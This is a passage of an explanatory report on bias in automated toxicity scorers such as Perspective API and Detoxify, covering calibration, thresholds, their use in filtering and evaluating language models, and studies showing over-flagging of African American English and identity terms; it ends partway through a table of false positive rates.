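# Bias in automated toxicity scorers and its spread into the training and evaluation of language models

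## What is a toxicity scorer, and where is it used in building language models?

A toxicity scorer is a program that rates how offensive or harmful a piece of text is, with a number or a label. Websites first used scorers to help moderators handle more comments than people could read. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also use them to help choose which texts a model learns from and which of its answers to encourage in training, and to rate how toxic its output is in published tests.

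Toxicity scorers miss abuse that avoids obvious words, and they flag harmless text, often because it is in a minority dialect, names an identity group or contains a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves. These false positives affect some groups more than others, and a language model built using a scorer can inherit them.

### How people's labels become a score

The best-documented scorer is Perspective API, a free service that Google's unit Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score text sent by other software. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reconstructed how Jigsaw built it. Jigsaw collected comments, some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and asked crowd workers to rate each one on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their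 answers into one label. Later documentation, which a software vendor reproduces in ModsysML's *Google*, gives three to ten raters per comment and a label equal to the share who called it toxic, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic is labeled 0.6.

A classifier then learns to predict the label from the text alone. Training assigns a penalty to each wrong prediction and adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the total. If *y* is the label and *p* the classifier's output, a common penalty is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes a scorer that DeepMind researchers trained with this kind of penalty. For a label of 0.6, the penalty is smallest when *p* is also 0.6, so training moves the output toward the share of raters who would object to the text.

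The newer version of Perspective was trained on 38 million labelled records in 18 languages, heavily skewed toward English (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022, *A New Generation of Perspective API*). OpenAI built a similar scorer, starting from a written list of harm categories and instructions for labellers, and added a procedure that searches for rare kinds of harm to label (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*).

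Toxicity labels depend on how raters understand the term. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the instructions to crowd workers joined the two conditions with "or", so a rater could mark a comment toxic for rudeness alone. A coarse joke between friends, for example, drives nobody out of the conversation and so falls outside the public definition, but a rater who followed the instructions might well have labelled it toxic.

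Raters also disagree with one another. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some form of disagreement among raters on 85% of comments. A classifier learns from a single label for each comment, which leaves out most of this disagreement.

### The main kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a word list, which flags any text containing a listed term. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, filtered it with a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. Welbl and colleagues note that such a list also removes text that uses those words harmlessly.

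Perspective and Detoxify, its most used open alternative, are both trained classifiers. Detoxify's makers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, and it covers seven languages. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective's and Detoxify's scores on a set of tweets, compared with 0.72 between Perspective's and those of OpenAI's scorer. Because the data behind Perspective and Detoxify share an origin, their closer agreement is weak evidence that either tool is right.

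OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and accepts both text and images. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns an overall flag, a yes-or-no answer for each category of harm (such as hate, harassment and self-harm) and a score for each category. It doesn't return a single toxicity score, so researchers who want one have to construct it, for instance by taking the highest category score.

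The most recent kind of toxicity scorer is the guard model, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are two with publicly released parameters. Whoever runs the model can rewrite the policy, so the user can decide what counts as unsafe instead of leaving that to the model's maker. In *RealHarm* (2025), a test on real chatbot failures, both models produced more false alarms than the commercial services.

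### What a score of 0.7 means

Using a score to make a decision requires a threshold, the value above which a text counts as toxic. Talk, a commenting tool for news sites, has a default threshold of 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. If a comment scores higher, the tool warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the tool withholds it and sends it to a human moderator.

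A toxicity score expresses how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, so a text that scores 0.9 is not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.7. A mild insult that everyone recognises as an insult can score higher than a veiled threat. Several papers interpret the score as a proportion of people. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety test suite for language models, takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven out of ten moderators would call the text toxic.

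That translation holds only if the scorer is calibrated. A scorer is calibrated for a given body of texts if its scores match how often raters judge the texts toxic, so that about 70% of texts scored around 0.7 are judged toxic. Sources disagree on whether Perspective is calibrated. Welbl and colleagues describe its scores as calibrated, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used benchmark, says the calibration was done with isotonic regression, which converts raw scores into observed frequencies while keeping their order. Lucy Vasserman, an engineer at Jigsaw, said in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* that the scores "already represent probabilities". Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, pointing out that Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that hardly any real collection of text resembles.

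These positions are closer than they look, because a score can be calibrated on one mix of texts and badly off on another. On the balanced mix, a score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7 to 3 that a text is toxic. If only one text in ten is toxic, and toxic and harmless texts each keep the same spread of scores, those odds shrink by a factor of nine, to 7 to 27. The chance that a text with a score of 0.7 is toxic then drops from 70% to about 21%.

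Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, found a very similar figure using real tweets. They took 1,000 tweets aimed at candidates in the 2017 British general election, spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores, and had five trained annotators label each one. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that a majority of the annotators would call the tweet toxic. The close match with the calculation may be partly luck, since the result also depends on who labels the tweets. The strictest annotator marked 103 tweets as toxic, and the most lenient marked 12. Perspective still ranked the tweets well, scoring a randomly chosen toxic tweet higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. This suggests that the order of the scores is more reliable than their literal values.

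OpenAI's scores require similar care. Its earlier documentation warned that they "should not be interpreted as probabilities", as quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. According to *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025), the company reports better calibration for its newer model.

The choice of threshold can change a finding considerably. One of the British candidates received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most of its users set the threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas *RealToxicityPrompts* and *aiXamine* use 0.5.

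### False positives and over-flagging

A false positive is a harmless text that the scorer flags. In an example from Jigsaw's slides, a naively trained model assigned 0.82 to the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." The false positive rate is the share of all harmless texts that the scorer flags at a given threshold.

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 harmless posts from each of two groups of writers and applies a threshold of 0.7. The scorer flags 40 posts from group A and 100 from group B. The false positive rates are 4% and 10%, so a harmless post from group B is two and a half times as likely to be flagged. The scorer is over-flagging group B, meaning its false positive rate is higher for that group's text than for another's.

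The scorer's overall accuracy may not reveal such a gap, particularly if group B wrote only a small part of the test set. Calibration doesn't rule out a gap either, because scores can be right on average while being too high for one group and too low for another. Raising the threshold will usually lower both rates, but it lets more real abuse through, and the ratio between the groups may stay the same or get worse.

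The measure also relies on people being able to tell which posts are harmless. If those people share the scorer's bias, they will count some of its false positives as correct, and the measured gap will be too small.

### Filter, reward and judge

Before training a language model on a large collection of text, a team can run a scorer over the collection and remove whatever scores above a threshold. A scorer or rule used this way is called a data filter. Welbl and colleagues trained several versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, removing documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively. These thresholds were experimental, but they are far below the 0.9 or 0.95 that Jigsaw recommends for filtering data, according to ModsysML's copy of its guidance, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. Hartmann and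 colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, so unless a team splits a long web page into pieces, the page's score reflects only its opening lines.

A scorer can also act on the model itself, either as a reward during training or as a steering signal while the model produces text. In reward-based training, a reward model scores candidate answers and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely; a low toxicity score can contribute to the reward. In the simplest steering method that Welbl and colleagues tested, the model writes up to four continuations of a prompt, and the system keeps the first one that a separate scorer rates below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none qualifies. A more elaborate method, PPLM, adjusts the model's internal state at each step in the direction that a small classifier associates with low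 toxicity, while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. In all these cases, the scorer's errors affect what the model writes, making it less likely to produce harmless sentences that the scorer wrongly rates as toxic.

Finally, a scorer can serve as judge, grading a model's outputs in a benchmark. *RealToxicityPrompts* supplies about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The tested model continues each one 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. One of the two main results is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. This rule magnifies false positives. If every continuation were harmless and the judge's errors were independent, the benchmark would still count 64% of prompts as producing toxic text at a false positive rate of 4%, and 93% at a rate of 10%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the inflation is probably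 smaller, but false positives still raise the result. Welbl and colleagues also point out that Perspective was trained on comments in online discussions, and that text from a language model lies outside both its training data and its intended use.

Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. She also warned that it is easy to filter too much, because online discussion of certain identities so often comes with harassment of people who have those identities.

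For academic work there are counts. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are critiques of the tool, and the researchers sorted the remaining 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline to compare other scorers with | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |

Two papers in five therefore concern the building or testing of language models. The categories are somewhat uncertain. One researcher assigned them by hand, and a language model used as a cross-check agreed on the type of use in about 80% of cases. There is also no category for rewards and steering, and the paper's list of datasets puts PPLM under filtering. The count omits whatever companies do without publishing.

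### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI capabilities have evolved and that "there is now less demand for a standalone tool." Jigsaw offers users no direct help moving to a replacement.

After that date, nobody can score new text with Perspective or recheck an old result. Rechecking was already difficult because Jigsaw had retrained the model over the years without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed record. Jigsaw's labels will also outlast the service through Detoxify, which was trained on them and remains in use.

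## Do scorers rate African American English and other language varieties as more toxic?

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar. Many but not all Black Americans speak it, as do some people who are not Black. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of its grammar. An unconjugated "be" marks a habit, so "I be at the office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. Speakers can leave out "is" and "are", as in "They walking too fast", and can use several negatives to make one negative statement, as in "He dont want no teacher yelling at him".

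Several studies have found that scorers rate African American English (AAE) as more toxic than White-aligned English (WAE), the variety these studies usually compare it with. It is harder to say how much of the gap is error, partly because the AAE tweets in these tests contain more swear words.

### Two ways to test for dialect bias

One way to test for this bias is to collect texts that people wrote for their own purposes, sort them by dialect and compare their toxicity scores. Tweets rarely include the author's race or dialect, so most researchers sort them with a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) describe in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They took 59.2 million location-tagged tweets posted in 2013 by 2.8 million people in the United States. For each tweet, they looked up the racial makeup of the surrounding census block group, an area of roughly 600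 to 3,000 people. A statistical model learned which words are associated with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods, and estimated how much of each tweet belongs to each category.

The neighbourhood is only a starting guess. When the model assigns a word to category *k*, the probability is roughly proportional to

(how common the word is in category *k*) × (*n* + 10*π*)

where *n* is the number of other words in the tweet already assigned to *k*, and *π* is that group's share of the population where the author tweets. Take a ten-word tweet by someone whose area is 80% white and 10% Black. If the model has assigned the other nine words to the Black-aligned category, the second factor is 9 + 1 = 10 for that category and 0 + 8 = 8 for the white-aligned one. The wording can therefore outweigh the address, and one author can write some tweets in AAE and others not.

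Blodgett and colleagues checked their model against features of AAE that linguists had already documented. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as probable in the Black-aligned category as outside it, and "iont" (for "I don't") was about 930 times as probable. Habitual "be" appeared about 12 times as often in tweets by Black-aligned users as in those by white-aligned users. Later researchers usually count a tweet as AAE when the model estimates its Black-aligned share at above 80%. The model learned from casual tweets, so its labels are less reliable on other kinds of text, such as web pages.

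Comparing real tweets shows how a scorer rates the language people post. It can't show on its own that the higher scores are wrong, because the two sets of tweets may also differ in subject, mood or amount of abuse. The comparison may also be partly circular, because the classifier recognises AAE mainly by vocabulary. If certain swear words help it do so, it will pick out tweets that contain them.

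The other way is to compare scores for paired texts that mean the same thing. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives Perspective's toxicity scores for two such pairs. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, and an AAE greeting with the same meaning, which contains a reclaimed form of the n-word, scored 90%. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) gives a pair with no swear word. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24, and Detoxify gave them 0.03 and 0.76.

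Comparing two versions of the same text rules out differences in subject, but a few chosen examples don't show how often scorers rate dialect as more toxic. The rewriting may also change more than the dialect. "Fuhgit" is an unusual spelling, and a scorer might react to it no matter who wrote it. Larger collections also contain changes unrelated to dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) examined a set of AAE tweets, used in earlier studies of dialect bias, that crowd workers had "translated" into standard English. The workers' instructions included changes to vocabulary and formality, so a difference in scores between the two versions could partly reflect formality.

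### The 2019 studies

Sap and colleagues worked mainly with two collections of tweets widely used to train hate speech classifiers. One held about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other held about 100,000, labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. In both, the more AAE a tweet contained according to the Blodgett classifier, the more likely it was to have a toxic label. The correlation between AAE and the label was 0.42 for "offensive" in the first collection and 0.36 for "abusive" in the second.

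They then trained a neural classifier on each collection and tested it on unseen tweets. The first classifier wrongly called 46.3% of AAE tweets offensive, against 9.0% of WAE tweets. The second wrongly called 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, against 4.5% of WAE tweets. Errors in the other direction were more common for WAE tweets. Among tweets not labelled normal, the second classifier called 30.5% of WAE tweets normal, against 4.2% of AAE tweets.

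The 46.3% may overstate the false positive rate for harmless text, because it is a share of the tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, which would include any they had labelled hate speech. It is also based on few tweets. According to *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), 98% of the 4,878 AAE tweets in that collection have a toxic label, compared with 80% of the tweets in standard English. That leaves about 100 harmless AAE tweets, and the 15% that Sap and colleagues held out for testing would contain about 15 of them, if both papers separated the dialects in the same way. The raters' own bias could also make the figure too low. In a separate experiment, people who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call an AAE tweet offensive, so some of the tweets that count as correctly flagged were probably harmless.

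The paper's best-known result is that AAE tweets are "up to two times more likely" to be labelled offensive. It comes from running the same classifiers on other tweets. On the Blodgett collection, the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for WAE tweets. The second gave average probabilities of abuse of 24.6% for AAE tweets and 11.4% for WAE tweets. Nobody had labelled these tweets for harm, so Sap and colleagues had to assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

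They also ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, so this test did not depend on a dialect classifier. The gap was smaller but did not disappear. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of about 1.5. If dialect is the cause, the gap should be smaller in this test, because Black authors write many of their tweets in standard English.

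In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a separate classifier on each of five labelled Twitter collections, using only the words and short phrases in each tweet. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from users whose language the Blodgett model rated as at least 80% Black-aligned, and did the same for white-aligned users. They compared how often each classifier applied its labels to the two groups' tweets.

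| Label, and who labelled the training tweets | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism (researchers) | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Sexism (feminist and anti-racism activists) | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Offensive (crowd workers) | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Harassment (researchers) | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Abusive (crowd workers) | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

These figures are the shares of all tweets that each classifier flagged, not false positive rates. The only label that white-aligned tweets received significantly more often was "racism" in the first collection, at 0.3% against 0.1%. Even expert labelling, in the activists' collection, did not remove the gap.

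The two studies agree closely, but they are not independent. The two crowd-labelled collections in the table are the ones Sap and colleagues used, and both studies rely on the Blodgett classifier and its 2013 tweets. Both studies also tested classifiers the researchers trained themselves, so they are evidence about the training data then in common use, and only indirectly about the scorers that websites and AI developers run.

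### Perspective, Detoxify and toxic-bert

Sap and colleagues reported that Perspective's toxicity score had correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 with AAE in the two labelled collections. In 100,000 random tweets from the Blodgett collection, the correlation was only 0.06, and the correlation with being a Black author was 0.04. The first two figures are high partly because the makers of both collections had searched for tweets containing terms from a hate speech lexicon. In everyday tweets, dialect accounts for very little of the variation in Perspective's scores. There could still be a large gap between dialects at the top of the scale, where thresholds are set, because most tweets in either dialect score low.

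Resende and colleagues examined the upper range of toxicity scores. They counted how many expressions from a dictionary of more than 1,800 African American English entries each text contained, then scored the texts with Perspective and two versions of Detoxify, one of them trained to reduce bias. In a sample of 500 tweets, the highest-scoring fifth of those with no listed expression scored 0.25 or more on Perspective, while the highest-scoring fifth of those with at least one scored about 0.55 or more. The gap was smaller in subtitles from YouTube film reviews and in transcripts of spoken interviews.

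The dictionary is a rough measure of dialect, though. Interviews with white speakers from Ohio contained slightly more of the listed expressions (480 per interview) than interviews with Black speakers (434). Many of the expressions must therefore be common in informal American speech generally, so the study is better evidence that scorers penalise certain informal vocabulary than that they penalise AAE itself.

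Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, scored tweets from the Blodgett dataset with toxic-bert, a more recent open classifier trained on comments from one of Jigsaw's public competitions. Ghimire used 10,000 tweets that the Blodgett model assigned to AAE with more than 80% confidence and 10,000 that it assigned to standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English, a ratio the paper reports as 1.8. The average score for "identity hate", an attack on someone's group, was 8.8 times as high for AAE.

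The 8.8-fold ratio for identity hate compares average scores of 0.046 and 0.005, both far below any normal threshold, so it does not mean that toxic-bert flags 8.8 times as many AAE tweets for identity hate. For toxicity, the median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must account for most of the difference in averages. A filter would remove those high-scoring tweets, and Ghimire found that toxic-bert flagged more AAE than standard English at every threshold between the extremes.

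Ghimire calls these flags false positives by assuming that all 20,000 tweets are harmless, but acknowledges that this is not strictly true. The study tested only one model, whose makers now recommend their newer Detoxify library instead, and did not control for swearing.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that the best-performing emotion-detection models wrongly found anger and disgust more often in AAE texts than in general American English. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, missed joy four times as often in AAE. Emotion labels are not toxicity labels, but both kinds of error make AAE seem more negative than it is. The results also show that a language model much newer than the classifiers of 2019 can still misread the tone of AAE.

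### How much of the gap is swearing?

The AAE tweets in these studies contain more words that scorers treat as offensive. Davidson and colleagues found the n-word in its "-a" spelling, which Black Americans typically use innocuously, in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The word "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. A scorer that responded only to those two words would still rate the Black-aligned tweets as more toxic on average.

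To test this, they repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of the words. They concluded that the disparities generally persist, though most become smaller. Their numbers can be read more sceptically. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the larger crowd-labelled collection flagged almost every tweet in both groups. It called 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones hate speech, and nearly all the rest abusive. The same happened with the n-word, and with the classifier trained on the other crowd-labelled collection. For these classifiers, once a tweet contained the word, dialect affected which toxic label it received but had almost no effect on whether it received one. The classifiers trained on the two collections labelled for sexism still showed a gap, and were about 1.5 times as likely to call a Black-aligned tweet with the n-word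 sexist as a white-aligned one.

Sap and colleagues removed words from the data one at a time and recalculated the correlation between AAE and toxic labels. The correlation with "abusive" hardly changed, but the correlation with "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets with the "-a" form of the n-word. No single word explains the pattern for "abusive", but a group of swear words still might.

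Harris and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on each of the two crowd-labelled collections and applied the resulting classifiers to AAE tweets. They then used a program to replace each swear word in about 6,000 of the tweets with a milder word of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". The share of these tweets that the first classifier labelled offensive fell from 96% to 64%. With the second classifier, the share labelled hate speech fell from 28% to 5%, and the share labelled abusive fell from 68% to 51%.

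Swear words clearly matter a lot, but most of the reworded tweets still counted as offensive or abusive. Imperfect rewording may explain some of this, since only 78% of the 50 tweets checked had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and broadly confirmed the effect, but found that its size depended on how they replaced the words. Neither set of figures shows how large the gap between dialects would be without swearing, because Harris and colleagues did not reword any WAE tweets in the same way.

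Grammar made little difference when analyzed separately. The first classifier called 28.5% of all 50,000 AAE tweets offensive. For tweets with distinctive auxiliary verbs such as "finna", with habitual "be", or with markers such as "ain't", the figure was between 27.9% and 28.7%. This suggests that the classifier reacts to vocabulary rather than sentence structure, although the comparison included only AAE tweets.

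Using regression, Resende and colleagues found that tweets with more AAE expressions received higher Perspective scores, even after controlling for swear words, other word categories and parts of speech. The effect was about a quarter as large as that of swear words (a coefficient of 0.22 against 0.86, with both counts scaled from 0 to 1). It also appeared in the film reviews and the interviews, and excluding every text with a swear word did not significantly change the results. One weakness is that the list of swear words may be incomplete. Harris and colleagues found that an earlier version of the word-counting software used in the regression lacked many swear words common in AAE.

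These results suggest that swearing and reclaimed slurs account for much of the gap, perhaps most of it on Twitter, and that other AAE vocabulary and spelling add a smaller amount. Whether the part due to swearing counts as bias depends on what the score is for. A children's website may want to block every swear word. That rule will affect AAE speakers more, but the scorer will have worked as intended. If the aim is to find comments that drive people out of a discussion, as in Jigsaw's definition, then flagging "I saw his ass yesterday" between friends is a mistake, and the part of the gap due to swearing counts as over-flagging too.

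There is also some evidence that models can learn to recognise harmless swearing. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite an earlier test in which four hate speech models classified sentences such as "That's a great fucking idea" almost perfectly. They attribute this to the many harmless examples of that kind the models had seen. If they are right, the models had learned the harmless uses of swearing common in general English, and could learn those common in AAE from more examples.

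### German and Hindi

There is less evidence on other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite two findings about Perspective that point in opposite directions. In one, Nogara and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable content in other languages. A company that applies one threshold to all its languages would therefore remove more harmless German text, and a researcher who compares average scores between countries could wrongly conclude that Germans are ruder.

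Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found the reverse for a Hindi insult, which Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. At any usual threshold, Perspective would flag the English word and miss the Hindi one. A single word can't show how common such misses are, but it shows a limit of the false positive rate as a measure of fairness. A scorer that barely recognises a language will flag little of it, harmless or not, so its false positive rate for that language will be low. Sabadin and colleagues found this when they tested five open systems in eleven languages. If they counted only false positives, the language that a system handled worst could look the most fairly treated.

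## Do scorers flag harmless identity terms and reclaimed slurs?

Several widely used scorers rate harmless sentences as more toxic when they contain an identity term, a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". The evidence is most consistent for "gay" and related words. This is harder to defend than reacting to swear words, which accounts for much of the gap between dialects and which a website may have good reason to want, because people need identity terms to say who they are. Scorers also often score reclaimed slurs wrongly.

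### Changing one word in a sentence

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw devised the standard test for identity terms in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). They had noticed that toxicity models gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They wrote sentence templates such as "Being ___ is great" and filled the gap with each identity term in turn. This produced 1,514 sentences for each of about 50 terms, or roughly 77,000 in all, half toxic and half harmless.

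Every term appears in the same sentences, so a scorer that ignored identity would have the same false positive rate for all of them. One of the paper's measures adds up the departures from this ideal:

Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

Here FPR is the false positive rate over the whole test set, and FPR*ₜ* is the rate for sentences containing term *t*. The sum is zero if the scorer treats every term alike.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used these templates to test five commercial services in 2024: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's text moderation service. The scores below are for one harmless template, averaged over the five services.

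| Term in "Being ___ is fun" | Average score |
|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.42 |
| Jewish | 0.40 |
| Christian | 0.36 |
| White | 0.33 |
| Black | 0.31 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 |
| Straight | 0.25 |
| Latinx | 0.24 |
| Asian | 0.21 |
| Male | 0.18 |
| Female | 0.16 |

The highest score is more than two and a half times the lowest, although none of the sentences insults anyone. "White" scores above "Black", "Latinx" and "Asian", so the order doesn't simply follow social disadvantage. All the averages are below 0.5, so a typical threshold wouldn't flag these sentences. The effect matters more in a longer text that already scores near the threshold, because one identity term can push it over.

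In the full test, the researchers replaced each of 34 terms for minority groups and women with a counterpart, such as "straight" for "gay" or "Christian" for "Muslim", in 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 real social media posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people scored higher than their counterparts on every service and in both kinds of text. "Gay" had the largest reported effect, raising the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. An increase of 0.24 is enough to move a text from 0.5 to above the 0.7 threshold that many websites use. Terms for Latin American people mostly scored lower than their white counterparts. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

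Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, ran Dixon and colleagues' sentences through a partly different set of services. They compared harmless sentences about each group with all the harmless sentences in the set. Perspective's median score for harmless sentences with LGBT terms was 3.6 times its overall median. OpenAI's endpoint flagged them at 3.6 times its overall rate, but flagged no harmless sentences about men, women, Christians, disabled people or any racial group. OpenAI had trained its scorer on sentences of this type, which seems to have worked for most groups but not for sexual orientation.

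Harmless sentences about straight people also received high scores, with a median on Perspective 2.3 times the overall median. Part of the effect therefore comes from mentioning any sexual orientation. Hartmann and colleagues removed that part by comparing "gay" with "straight", and still found a gap between the two.

Disability terms can also raise toxicity scores. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, reported that Perspective scored "I am a tall person" at 0.03, "I am a deaf person" at 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62. When they replaced "he" or "she" in sentences from Reddit with phrases for disabled people, scores tended to rise, especially for phrases that disability organisations advise against.

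In the later test by Proebsting and colleagues, Perspective's median score for harmless template sentences about disability was still 2.9 times its overall median. Services that report separate categories of harm were also more likely to flag disability-related text for self-harm, an association that a single toxicity score would not show.

### Measuring bias without a threshold

A scorer that looks fair at a threshold of 0.9 may look unfair at 0.5. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures that avoid this problem because they depend only on how a scorer ranks texts. They are based on the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

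For any identity group, they calculate three versions:

- **Subgroup AUC** uses only texts that mention the group. If it is low, the scorer has trouble telling abuse from harmless talk about that group.
- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic texts that don't mention the group with harmless texts that do. If it is low, harmless mentions of the group score too high, which leads to false positives.
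- **BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless texts that don't mention the group with toxic texts that do. If it is low, abuse that mentions the group scores too low, and the scorer will miss some of it.

Suppose a scorer ranks eight comments like this:

| Score | Mentions "gay" | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | yes | yes |
| 0.80 | no | yes |
| 0.70 | yes | no |
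| 0.65 | no | yes |
| 0.60 | yes | no |
| 0.20 | no | no |
| 0.10 | no | no |

Among the four comments that mention "gay", both toxic ones score above both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BPSN AUC compares the toxic comments that don't mention "gay", which score 0.80 and 0.65, with the harmless ones that do, which score 0.70 and 0.60. The scorer ranks three of these four pairs correctly but places the harmless comment at 0.70 above the toxic one at 0.65, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. The BNSP AUC is 1, because both toxic comments that mention "gay" score far above the two harmless comments that don't.

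The AUC for all eight comments is 15/16, or about 0.94, which is high. But any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment at 0.65 will also flag the harmless one at 0.70. A scorer that adds a fixed amount to the score of every comment containing "gay" produces this pattern. The addition doesn't change the order of scores among those comments, so it shows up only when they are compared with comments from the other group.

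Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that has since closed. Human raters had marked which identities the comments mentioned, so the researchers could test for bias in ordinary writing rather than in short template sentences like those used by Hartmann and colleagues, which average five words.

### False positives in real text

In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, an early test on real text, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) collected 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity group. They assumed that politicians would not tweet anything toxic, so they counted every flag as a mistake. Perspective flagged 10.3% of the tweets. These included two harmless tweets about grim subjects: one commemorated the victims of the Holocaust, and the other said that when bias drives discipline, "black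 girls miss out on the chance to learn." The researchers didn't score the same politicians' other tweets, so the 10.3% doesn't show how much the identity terms contributed.

Hartmann and colleagues measured false positive rates on several collections of text that human raters had labelled. The table gives the rates for three of them: comments from Civil Comments, short social media posts from HateXplain, and mostly machine-written statements about minority groups from ToxiGen.

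| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 1.2% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 7.2% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 5.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 16.4% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 39.1% |

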